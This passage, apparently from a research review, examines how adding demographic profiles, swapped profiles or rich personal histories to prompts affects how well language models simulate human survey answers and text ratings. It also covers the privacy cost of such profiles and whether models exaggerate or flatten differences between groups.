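That average combines opposite effects on different groups. In the instruction-tuned models, the profile improved the match for White raters, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree. It worsened the match for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with a graduate degree. The match worsened most for Black raters, by 0.033 across the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it worsened by 0.087 on offensiveness, equivalent to moving about a third of the answers one option in the wrong direction. No minority profile worsened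 the match on politeness.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities. Their summary fits the results for race well but those for education poorly, since people who had not gone beyond high school gained and those with graduate degrees lost.

Their explanation is the same general push that improved the politeness ratings. The models had started too low on politeness, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 against 0.58 for people, so larger upward pushes brought a better match. On offensiveness, the profiles tended to push instruction-tuned models' ratings up, away from the human ratings, and base models' ratings down, towards them. The correlation between the size of the upward push and the change in the match was −0.93.

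Part of the base models' advantage is therefore a correction unrelated to the group in the prompt. This also explains how a profile can move ratings in the right direction for a group and still make them less accurate. Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, and the profile raised the ratings. But the instruction-tuned models' ratings were already high enough, so nearly all of the increase added error.

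Larger models were no better at using a profile. Model size correlated strongly with overall match to human ratings (0.85 among the instruction-tuned models) but not with the profile's effect (0.02 across all 23 models). Larger models rate the texts better, which raises their scores for every group, but they don't capture the differences between groups any better.

### Age, gender, race and education separately

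Most experiments add all the attributes at once, so it is impossible to tell which one changed the answer. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested them one at a time. Subtracting the average shift for one group from that for another removes the shift that all profiles share and leaves the difference created by the labels.

| Gap in average rating (scale from 0 to 1) | Real raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
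|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White, offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Black minus White, politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Black minus White, intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White, offensiveness | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Asian minus White, politeness | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Asian minus White, intimacy | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
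| Women minus men, politeness | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Women minus men, intimacy | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The race labels contain some information. Both kinds of model get the direction right in four of the six comparisons, though that is not much better than chance. The base models reproduce the gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness almost exactly, but the same labels reverse the gap on politeness. These differences between averages are small, so single rows are weak evidence.

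Gender is the clearest case of models adding a difference that is practically absent from the human ratings. Women and men gave the comments practically the same average rating for offensiveness, but the instruction-tuned models rated the comments as more offensive when the prompt described a woman. Without a profile, the models had matched women's and men's ratings equally well, so there was no bias towards men for the profile to correct.

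For instruction-tuned models, none of the eight age brackets had an effect distinguishable from zero. Combining race and gender did not fix the errors of either. The match still got worse for Black men (by 0.019) and Black women (by 0.036).

The survey by Taday Morocho and colleagues gives weak evidence of a different pattern for race and education. With the profile, Qwen3's exact matches rose from 35.2% to 36.8% for Black respondents and from 40.3% to 40.7% for White respondents. Both models gained 2 to 3 points for the least educated people and nothing for the most educated. The groups that the models had matched worst therefore improved slightly more, but none of these changes was significant, and the least educated group had only 45 people. Every respondent also had a full profile, so an improvement for Black respondents could have come from the clause about income or religion as easily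 as from the one about ethnicity.

Gender again shows no stable benefit. Qwen3 gained 1.6 points for women and nothing for men, while Llama-2 lost slightly for both.

### When the prompt already contains the person's opinion

A demographic profile is supposed to stand in for things the researcher doesn't know about a person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested what a profile adds when the prompt already includes the most relevant fact, the person's earlier opinion on the same topic. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three Reddit comments on each topic. A model predicted each person's second answer from a prompt containing the first answer, the person's familiarity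 with the topic, the comments, and a profile of demographics and personality traits.

The researchers removed the demographics, the personality traits or both, and repeated the test on three models. The table gives the average difference between the real and simulated second answers on a five-point scale.

| Profile in the prompt | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and personality | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
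| Personality only | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Demographics only | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the demographics had no consistent effect on accuracy. Qwen3 became somewhat less accurate, GPT-5 Mini may have become slightly more accurate, and Llama's error stayed about the same.

This measure has a serious weakness, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With the full profile, GPT-5 Mini's average difference was only 0.011 points, but its prediction for a single person was typically off by 0.82 points. A profile could make individual predictions better or worse without changing the average difference. The test therefore shows that the profile did not correct a general bias, but it does not show whether the profile improved individual predictions.

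A separate analysis suggests that the profile could add little. Among the real participants, neither personality nor demographics predicted how far a person's opinion moved, except for one employment category. The models sometimes used these attributes anyway. GPT-5.2's simulated opinion changes varied with ethnicity and educational qualifications, although the real participants' changes did not.

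The profile failed more clearly when Pohl and colleagues left out the first answer and asked the models to predict it from the person's demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic. None of the six models reproduced the real distribution of opinions, and they generally predicted too few strong views in either direction. The six included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the failure is not confined to small or old models. When the models then predicted the second answer from their own guess at the first, all six became significantly biased.

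### How wording changes the result

The same profile can produce different answers when the wording around it changes. Beck and colleagues tried three versions of their instruction while keeping the profile the same. A paraphrase changed up to 35% of OPT-IML's predictions on one dataset. Dropping the instruction and giving only the profile and the text changed up to 95%. Predictions without a profile were often just as unstable, so much of this sensitivity is unrelated to demographics. A small gain from adding a profile may be no larger than the effect of rephrasing the prompt.

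Lutz and colleagues tested the wordings described earlier on five instruction-tuned models. They combined each of the three role formats (such as the interview) with each of the three ways of indicating gender and ethnicity (such as a name). In one task, the models described themselves as members of 15 groups. In another, they answered 100 questions from American opinion polls as members of eight groups.

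The prompt's wording strongly affected the self-descriptions. Prompts that used names or an interview format produced fewer words that set a group apart, such as "resilience" for Black people or "heritage" for anyone who was not White. When the prompt said to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote nearly all its self-descriptions in a language other than English, but it wrote them all in English in the interview format.

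The effect on the survey answers was smaller. In OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate of the five models, the average earth mover's distance from the real groups' answers was 0.12 when an interview stated the attributes openly and 0.14 with every other wording. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. The interview that used only a name produced the least stereotyped self-descriptions, but its survey answers were no more accurate than those from a direct instruction.

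Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse on average than random answers. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It often identified the answer most people in a group would choose, but gave almost no probability to the answers the rest would choose.

Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that it made results worse for instruction-tuned models. When these models stated their own demographics in an interview, the profile's effect fell by another 0.020 on average and became negative for all sixteen groups. The format had little effect on base models.

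The two findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Lutz and colleagues compared the wordings with one another and had no prompt without a profile. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the interview with the same interview minus the exchange about demographics. The tasks also differed, with opinion polls in the first study and ratings of texts in the second. An interview may well give more accurate answers than a direct instruction but less accurate answers than an interview that leaves the demographics out. A researcher who switches to the interview format on Lutz and colleagues' advice therefore needs to compare it with an interview that has no profile.

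### Experiments in which a profile clearly helped

Some recent experiments find a clear benefit. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), personas consistently brought the distribution of simulated answers closer to the human one than a prompt with no information about the person did. They also increased the number of exact matches with individuals' answers, though that number stayed low. The simulated answers did not reproduce which respondents resembled each other. How the researchers built the persona and retrieved information for it mattered more than which model they used.

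The source of the information seems to matter too. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested personas made from records of people's behaviour. These rarely did better than a prompt with a single demographic attribute, partly because the records had little to do with the survey questions and partly because the method often inferred people's demographics wrongly. Using the true demographics improved the results substantially. Invented detail seems to add less. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models and found that the average score was about the same with fictional biographies as with bare demographics.

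An attribute also helps more when it is closely tied to the answer. Hu and Collier tested survey questions that people's attributes explained to different degrees. The better the attributes predicted the real answers, the more accurate the models became with a profile. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the human answers could explain. This pattern fits the large gain from naming the country in the European Social Survey, because average opinions differ a great deal between countries. Before simulating patients, a hospital could run the same check with a regression on a small sample of real answers. If age and education explain 2% of the variance, adding them to the prompt can help very little.

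Whether a profile helps may also depend on how much people disagree. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) propose that profiles should help most on questions that divide people. They reason that a model without a profile tends to give the majority's answer. If nearly everyone agrees, that answer is already right for most people, and a profile can only move the model away from it. The model needs information about the person when opinions are split, so that it can predict when that person will differ from the majority.

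Work on text ratings supports this only in part. Hu and Collier found the largest gains on texts where many raters disagreed but their ratings were close together, such as a comment that some call slightly toxic and others moderately toxic. Contrary to what Fröhling and colleagues propose, two earlier studies they cite found that models reproduced human ratings better when the raters largely agreed. These findings may conflict partly because the comparisons measure different things. Questions on which people agree are easier to answer correctly with or without a profile, so high accuracy on them does not show that the profile helped.

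## Experiments that swap or enrich the profile

When a profile brings simulated answers closer to real ones, the gain may come from facts about the respondent, or any plausible profile might have done as well. Researchers can find out by giving the model somebody else's profile. They can also add to the respondent's own profile, with earlier answers, interviews or records of behaviour, and see whether the extra detail helps. (Giving simulated patients the symptoms of a real person is also a form of enrichment, which the section on clinicians' ratings covers.)

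### Whose profile the model gets

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough swapping experiment, published in November 2026, on two surveys that real Americans had already completed. They took 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a 2019 wave of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel on economic inequality. They took another 1,513 respondents and 27 questions from a 2023 module of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) on national identity and citizenship.

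For each question, the model predicted a respondent's answer from a prompt containing eight of that person's answers to other questions in the same survey. A fixed rule selected the eight questions regardless of the person's answers. In the Pew panel, the rule also excluded questions from the same family as the target question, so that the model could not simply copy a near-identical answer.

The eight answers stayed the same, and only the profile changed. The profile was the respondent's own record of up to 15 demographic fields, that of another randomly chosen respondent, that of a random adult from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, or a synthetic persona from a generator that imitates census distributions. In the baseline, the model was given only the respondent's country. The experiment used eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and three commercial models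 (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5). The commercial models were tested only on the Pew questions.

The table shows the median results for the eleven open models on the Pew panel. A positive gain means a smaller error than with the earlier answers alone. The last column gives the share of 1,281 clear differences between real groups that also appeared in the simulated answers.

| Profile added to the eight earlier answers | Gain for individual answers (Brier score) | Gain for population estimates (percentage points) | Group differences reproduced |
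|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.6% |
| Own record, 15 fields | +0.026 | +0.7 | 41.8% |
| Own record, 10 fields | +0.025 | +1.1 | 40.0% |
| Own record, 4 fields | +0.013 | +0.8 | 31.3% |
| Another respondent's record, 10 fields | −0.020 | +0.4 | 10.7% |
| Census record, 10 fields | −0.014 | +0.8 | 12.9% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 fields | −0.015 | +0.8 | 18.0% |
| Synthetic persona, 9 fields | −0.012 | −0.5 | 15.5% |

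Giving a model the respondent's own profile makes its predictions of individual answers only slightly more accurate. With the full record, the median model's Brier score fell by 3% on the Pew questions and by 1% on the ISSP questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra improved about twice as much as the median open model. Most models were less accurate with a stranger's profile than with no profile, so they do use the profile, even when it belongs to someone else.

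For population estimates, it hardly matters whose profile the model gets. Census records and four-field personas helped the median open model about as much as the respondents' own records did. GPT-6.1 Terra was an exception: it gained 2.5 points from the respondents' own records and only 0.8 from shuffled ones. These gains are all too small to make a simulated survey accurate. With the earlier answers alone, the open models' estimates were 22 to 51 points from the real distributions, while the regression trained on human answers was about 2 points away.

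A profile can look much more valuable when the prompt contains nothing else about the person. In a run of seven models without the earlier answers, profiles improved population estimates by 8 to 10 points, and shuffled profiles did as well as the respondents' own. This tie is expected because, when prompts differ only in their profiles, shuffling just changes which respondent gets which prompt, and the average over all prompts stays practically the same. The census records describe people other than the respondents, so they are better evidence that population estimates don't need the respondents' own data.

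Comparisons between groups depend most on having the right profile. With the respondent's own record, the median model reproduced 41.8% of the real differences between groups, up from 22.6% with no profile. Every substitute profile lowered the share below that baseline. A wrong label pulls a person's simulated answer towards a group they don't belong to, which makes the real groups look more alike.

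The same record improved the regression far more than it improved the language models. The share of group differences the regression reproduced rose from 41.8% to 82.2%, and its average error on the size of a difference fell by 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for the median language model. The language models therefore did not use most of the information in the profile that could have improved group comparisons.

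### Removing fields and adding invented ones

Shortening the respondent's own record from 15 fields to 10 did little harm overall, but it worsened comparisons between groups defined by the missing fields. For example, the ten-field version left out religion, and the median model reproduced only 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%. The regression still reproduced half of those differences without the religion field, so the remaining fields and answers contained relevant information that the language models did not use.

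*Answering the persona, not the person* tested how GPT-5-mini responds when profile fields are missing. The study gave the model 1,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, each with 31 attributes, and then withheld the three most influential ones. About 53% of the answers changed, compared with roughly 30% when the model answered the same prompt twice. The answers also became less varied, with the average share of the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. In an earlier run that withheld only the strongest attribute, the next one in the ranking became the best predictor for 13 of the 15 questions. A model with an incomplete profile may thus fall back on another attribute or a common answer without giving any sign that something is missing.

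Adding invented detail didn't help either. The nine-field synthetic persona, which included an exact age, an occupation and a city, made the median model's population estimates worse than they were with no profile. A four-field version of the same persona improved them.

### Group differences that come from the label

Wang and colleagues then ran the regrouping test described earlier on the shuffled profiles, sorting the same simulated answers once by the label in the prompt and once by the respondents' real groups. The median model's answers reproduced 36% of the real group differences in the Pew panel and 25% in the ISSP when sorted by label, but 12% in both surveys when sorted by real group.

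The income label in a profile can strongly affect a model's answers. Real respondents with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the median model received shuffled profiles, its answers differed by 51 points between the two income labels but by only 2 points between people who really had those incomes. The eight earlier answers came from the real person and often concerned money, but they made almost no difference to the gap.

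The runs without earlier answers support the same conclusion. Given only the respondent's own profile, seven models reproduced a median of 40% of the differences between groups in the Pew panel. Adding eight of the person's answers raised that to 42%. The models therefore reproduced group differences almost entirely from the demographic profile.

Given the same shuffled profiles, the regression reproduced more of the differences between people's real groups than the median language model did. It reproduced 27% of them in the Pew panel, more than twice the median model's share, but only 15% in the ISSP, against 12% for the median model. The evidence that language models use less of the information about the real person than they could is therefore strong for the Pew panel and weak for the ISSP.

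Wang and colleagues used a single random shuffle, and the earlier answers came from the same survey as the questions to be predicted. A company that uses old answers to predict a new survey has less relevant information about each person. Wang and colleagues suspect that label-following would be stronger in that case, but they cannot show this with their data.

### Facts about people's lives and opinions about the world

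Even with the right profile, the eleven open models together missed 55% of the real group differences across the two surveys. The simulated differences also tended to be too small. For the median model, the median ratio of simulated to human difference was 0.21 in both surveys. About one in nine of the clear differences in the simulated answers were in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues found that the errors were much more common on Pew questions about people's attitudes, such as what the government should provide, than on those about their circumstances, such as savings and debts. With the respondent's own profile, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, so the profile and the earlier answers contained enough information to recover most of the differences in both.

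In one of the reversed differences, Roman Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven open models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. The view that the federal government should not prioritise narrowing economic inequality was 20 points less common among Black respondents than among White ones. Seven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression gave a gap of 17 points.

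Overall, the simulated answers were worst at reproducing attitude differences by religion and ethnic origin. The median ratio for differences between religious groups in the Pew panel was zero, so the typical difference disappeared. For ethnic origin in the ISSP, the ratio was 0.01.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models preserve differences in circumstances because these are closely tied to income, age and education, whereas people in the same group can hold very different attitudes. A model can predict from the label alone that a household earning $100,000 a year is likely to own shares, but the label is a much weaker guide to what that household thinks of taxes. The division into circumstances and attitudes was exploratory and came from looking at some of the same data, so it needs a test on new questions. If it holds up, it would matter for health surveys, which ask both what happened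 to people (whether they went to an emergency room) and what they thought of it (whether the doctor explained things clearly).

Models also vary widely around the median. In each of the five families with two sizes, the larger model reproduced more of the Pew differences, by 6 to 18 points. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reproduced 60% with a median ratio of 0.85, and GPT-6.1 Terra reproduced 59% with a ratio of 0.64. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had ratios below 0.02. Small models therefore shrink group differences severely, and the best ones shrink them moderately. Even the best models miss about two in five of the Pew differences, most of which a simple regression finds.

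### What the profile costs in privacy

A profile taken from a real record also exposes the person it describes. Wang and colleagues counted how many of their 1,000 Pew respondents had a combination of values that was unique in the public data file of 6,878 people.

| Information in the prompt | Respondents unique in the file |
|---|---|
| Four demographic fields | 0.1% |
| Eight earlier answers | 18% |
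| Four fields and eight answers | 90% |
| Fifteen fields | 95% |
| Fifteen fields and eight answers | 100% |

The four fields (region, sex, age group and education) don't identify a respondent on their own, since a typical respondent shares them with about 1.5 million American adults. The eight answers are more revealing, but most people still share theirs with someone else in the file. The fields and answers combined are unique for nine people in ten, because each fact separates people who match on the others. Anyone who knew those facts about a respondent could find the matching row and read the rest of that person's answers.

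The table shows how distinctive the prompts are, not how often someone would be identified, because Wang and colleagues did not estimate how likely an outsider is to know such facts. It also shows that trimming the profile protects people very little if the prompt keeps their answers. Adding a care history can only make a prompt more distinctive, since each added fact narrows the set of people who match. If the model runs on a company's servers, the record also goes to a third party.

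Researchers can report results for a group without telling the model which group each person belongs to, because the survey organisation already has the records and can sort the simulated answers itself. The respondents' own records added little to the open models' population estimates, so Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can make such estimates without them. Comparing groups requires only the fields of the record that define those groups.

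### Twins built from interviews and hundreds of answers

A digital twin, a simulation of one particular person, can draw on far more than demographic fields and eight answers. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the twins predicted the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when asked again. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites 86% for twins based on interviews and surveys and 74% for simulations based on demographics alone.

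That result did much to make digital twins popular, and it remains the best-known evidence that richer personal data make simulated answers more accurate. However, the interview data are not public. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody outside the project can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Predicting a participant's party, for example, is a weak test if they spent ten minutes of the interview talking about politics.

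*Twin-2K-500* (2025) made this kind of research easier to check by publishing over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. On questions held back from the prompt, the accuracy of simulated twins built from these answers was 87% of the participants' own consistency. But the study did not compare the twins with simulations based only on demographics, so it could not show how much the 500 answers contributed.

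Peng and colleagues added that comparison. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and asked each person's twin the same questions. The main tests used GPT-4.1 with all of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, about 128,000 characters. Accuracy was the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale, subtracted from one:

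Accuracy = 1 − (average distance / length of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. For each of 164 outcomes, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the people's answers and their twins' answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona (over 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
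| Demographics only (14 answers) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full persona beat random answers by 0.119 in accuracy, but the model achieved 0.105 of that without any information about the person. Demographics added 0.012. The person's remaining answers, which made up nearly the whole prompt, added 0.002, a difference that was not statistically significant.

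A poor choice of model does not explain the result either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, several temperatures, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data. Ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave the best overall results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full persona did about as well.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Florès (2026) found much the same with the twins from *Twin-2K-500*. Accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation. The result supports Peng and colleagues' finding but is not an independent replication, because both studies used people from the same dataset.

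### How correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't

Correlation rose from 0.145 to 0.197 with the full persona, which seems to contradict the accuracy results. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, so each is one point off. Twins based on the full persona might answer 3 and 5, which are still one point off, but the higher answer now comes from the twin of the person who feels less in control.

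In the real data for this question, the full persona made the twins much better at ranking people, raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. It made them barely better at giving people's actual answers, as accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A formula shows why a weak correlation buys so little accuracy. It uses squared errors, which are easier to take apart than Peng and colleagues' absolute distances:

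Mean squared error = b² + s_h² + s_t² − 2·r·s_t·s_h

Here b is the gap between the average human answer and the average twin answer, s_h and s_t are the standard deviations of the human and twin answers, and r is the correlation between them. If every twin gave the twins' average answer, the error would be b² + s_h². Differences between the twins reduce this error only if s_t is less than 2·r·s_h. With a correlation of 0.197, the twins' standard deviation must therefore be less than about 39% of the human one.

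Even with the best possible spread, the part of the squared error that comes from differences between people falls only by r², which is 4% for the full persona and 2% for demographics. This lowers the typical error by about 2% and 1%. A bias in the average answer can easily outweigh a gain of that size. The twins' mean answer was, on average, 0.35 human standard deviations from the real mean, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people.

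A hospital needs the correlation if it wants to know which patients are more likely to misunderstand a leaflet, and the accuracy if it wants to know how well they will understand it. A correlation of 0.2 is informative for the first purpose but too weak to pick out individuals. Some participants saw different versions of a question, so part of the correlation reflects the version rather than the person. This is how the empty persona could reach 0.080.

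Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their interview-based twins, but it can't be compared with Peng and colleagues' figure. Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. A twin can get a high correlation across questions just by agreeing with the statements that nearly everyone agrees with.

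Peng and colleagues also compared the simulations with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-persona twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of the demographics-only twins, 0.175 from the empty persona's and 0.252 from the real people's. The researchers take this as a sign that the twins rely heavily on demographics even when the prompt contains hundreds of other facts. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, since simulations from the same model share its biases and lack the randomness of human answers. But the regrouping test, which used a different method, also showed this reliance.

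### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of simulated "twins" of its own panellists. Pew gave a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew already knew a great deal about these panellists, so missing background information is unlikely to explain the errors.

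In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Wang and colleagues found that the model mostly understated these differences on an older Pew survey, a disagreement the next section discusses. One difference in method is that Pew drew a single answer from each twin, while Wang and colleagues used the model's full probabilities.

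### Data that is close to the question

More personal data has helped in some experiments, usually when the data was closely related to the questions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tested this by varying the data available to the researcher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a persona from each person's records, and the study then used 30 personas per demographic group to predict that group's answers in five American surveys.

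Personas made from records outside the target survey rarely beat a prompt that gave one demographic attribute, partly because Claude had to guess who the people were. Personas from other surveys beat the single attribute in only one of twelve comparisons. When the researchers used people's true demographics to assign the personas to groups, the personas beat it in six of the twelve.

The best results came from using part of the target survey. The researchers wrote personas from 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey and tested them on the rest. With true demographics included, the personas consistently beat the single attribute once they drew on 40% or more of the questions. At 80%, their total variation distance from the real groups' answers was 0.008 to 0.020 lower than the single attribute's in all three random splits of the questions. The gains were largest for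 small groups, which are the hardest to survey.

Those improvements are modest for so much data. A researcher who has asked people 80% of a questionnaire could usually ask the remaining 20% as well. The study measured only how closely the simulated groups matched the real groups, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that twins predict individuals poorly.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* found that a free-text description of each person made some models more accurate, and others less accurate, at estimating differences between supporters of different parties. The paper suggests that a longer history may improve the average individual answer without improving the particular group comparison a researcher needs. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer persona descriptions pushed simulated answers in a more progressive direction.

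Personal data helped most clearly when a model learned from a person's own past answers to the same kind of question. In the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues described earlier, an identification number for each rater helped the model much more than the rater's demographics did. Because the number itself says nothing about the rater, the model could benefit from it only by learning how that person had rated other texts, for instance whether they tended to find comments offensive. Adding age, gender, race and education to the number made no substantial difference. The versions with the number also better predicted how much raters would disagree about a text.

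None of this carried over to raters whose ratings were not in the model's training data. Personal data of this kind can be used to fill in missing answers from people who have already rated similar texts, but it can't replace answers from patients who have never been asked.

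## Are differences between groups exaggerated or flattened?

Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested shrank them, especially on attitudes. Other survey studies conflict in the same way. The results conflict partly because some researchers measure how far apart two groups' answers are, while others measure how well a person's group predicts their answer. The second measure also depends on how much a group's members disagree with one another, and language models remove much of that disagreement.

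### Evidence on both sides

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report the most striking exaggerations. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real participants and had them answer ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. For each question and attribute, they calculated how much of the variance in the answers lay between groups:

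Share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

If group membership explains 0% of the variance in answers, knowing someone's group does not help to predict their answer, and if it explains 100%, the group determines the answer completely. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles (whether everyone is better off if the man works and the woman looks after the home), but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers.

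These are extreme cases. The models' median excess over the human share was only 3 to 14 percentage points, excluding one model whose output was mostly unusable. But chance can't explain the extremes, even with only about 100 simulated people per question. If 100 people in seven political groups answered at random, group membership would explain about 6% of the variance on average.

The models relied heavily on demographics but were still not good at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues used other participants' data to build a table of each demographic group's most common answer. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 39% of people's answers correctly, compared with 17 to 25% for the models' single answers.

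*Answering the persona, not the person* calls the same pattern "over-determination". Each of its profiles contained ten facts about a European's circumstances and 21 ratings of their personal values, such as how important it was to them to follow rules. A regression on these profiles could predict 19% of the variance in real people's answers, compared with 70% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% for GPT-5-mini. The human figure is low partly because people do not answer a question the same way every time. But for this inconsistency to explain the whole difference from GPT-5-mini, noise would have to account for over 75% of the variation in people's answers to a typical question.

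Some of the evidence for flattening comes from older models. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as participants in an American election survey and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those of the real participants, but its individual ratings varied less. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They use "flatten" to mean portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are.

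*Population Fidelity* tests for flattening in a different sense, by measuring the distances between groups. The researchers sorted World Values Survey participants into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They divided the typical distance between the groups' simulated answers by the typical distance between their real answers, so a ratio below 1 means the model understates the differences. The ratio was 0.29 for Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that Boelaert and colleagues (2025) had tested on a question about happiness in *Machine Bias*. For seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the ratio was below 1 in 43 of 52 tests and above 1 in the other nine. All the tests on happiness and political ideology showed flattening, while some of those on religious attendance and trust in other people showed flattening and others showed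 exaggeration.

Exaggerated group differences were somewhat more common in tests that sampled full answers (6 of 28) than in tests that read the model's answer probabilities (3 of 24). Flattening was far more common than exaggeration with both methods.

### How a smaller gap can explain more of the variance

A model can shrink the gap between groups and still make group membership a much better predictor of simulated answers than it is of real ones.

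| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance within groups | 9 | 0.3 |
| Total variance | 10 | 0.8 |
| Share explained by group | 10% | 62.5% |
| Gap between the two averages | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With two groups of equal size, the gap between their averages is twice the square root of the variance between them, so it falls from 2.0 in the human answers to 1.4 in the simulated ones. But the variance within the groups falls much further, to a thirtieth of the human level, so the share of variance explained by group rises from 10% to 62.5%.

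A general rule follows from dividing each of the model's variances by the human one. If b is this ratio for the variance between groups and w for the variance within them, then

- the gap shrinks when b is less than 1
- the share explained rises when w is less than b

Both happen whenever w < b < 1. In the example, b is 0.5 and w is 0.03.

*Answering the persona, not the person* gives a real example, a question about how interested people are in politics. The first two rows show fractions of the total human variance.

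| Interest in politics | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the profile | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Remaining variance | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Share explained by the profile | 21% | 44% | 41% |

The profile explained half as much variance in Gemini's answers as in the human ones, and a quarter as much in GPT-5-mini's. Yet the share of total variance it explained doubled, because the models' answers varied much less overall. Gemini answered "quite interested" in politics for 80% of the simulated people and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of the real ones. A fifth of the real people were not at all interested, an answer the models almost never gave.

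Given this arithmetic, Chen and colleagues' shares do not conflict with the two older studies. Bisbee and colleagues found too little variation overall, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found too little within groups. Losing variation within groups raises a group's share of the variance. The high shares are also compatible with the small distances in *Population Fidelity*, since those distances do not depend on how much variance remains within each group.

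### Where the studies still disagree

The arithmetic doesn't explain why some studies found the gaps themselves to be too large. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each group that answered at the upper end of the scale, then measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest shares. Depending on the model, the median simulated gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the human one in the American survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the World Values Survey.

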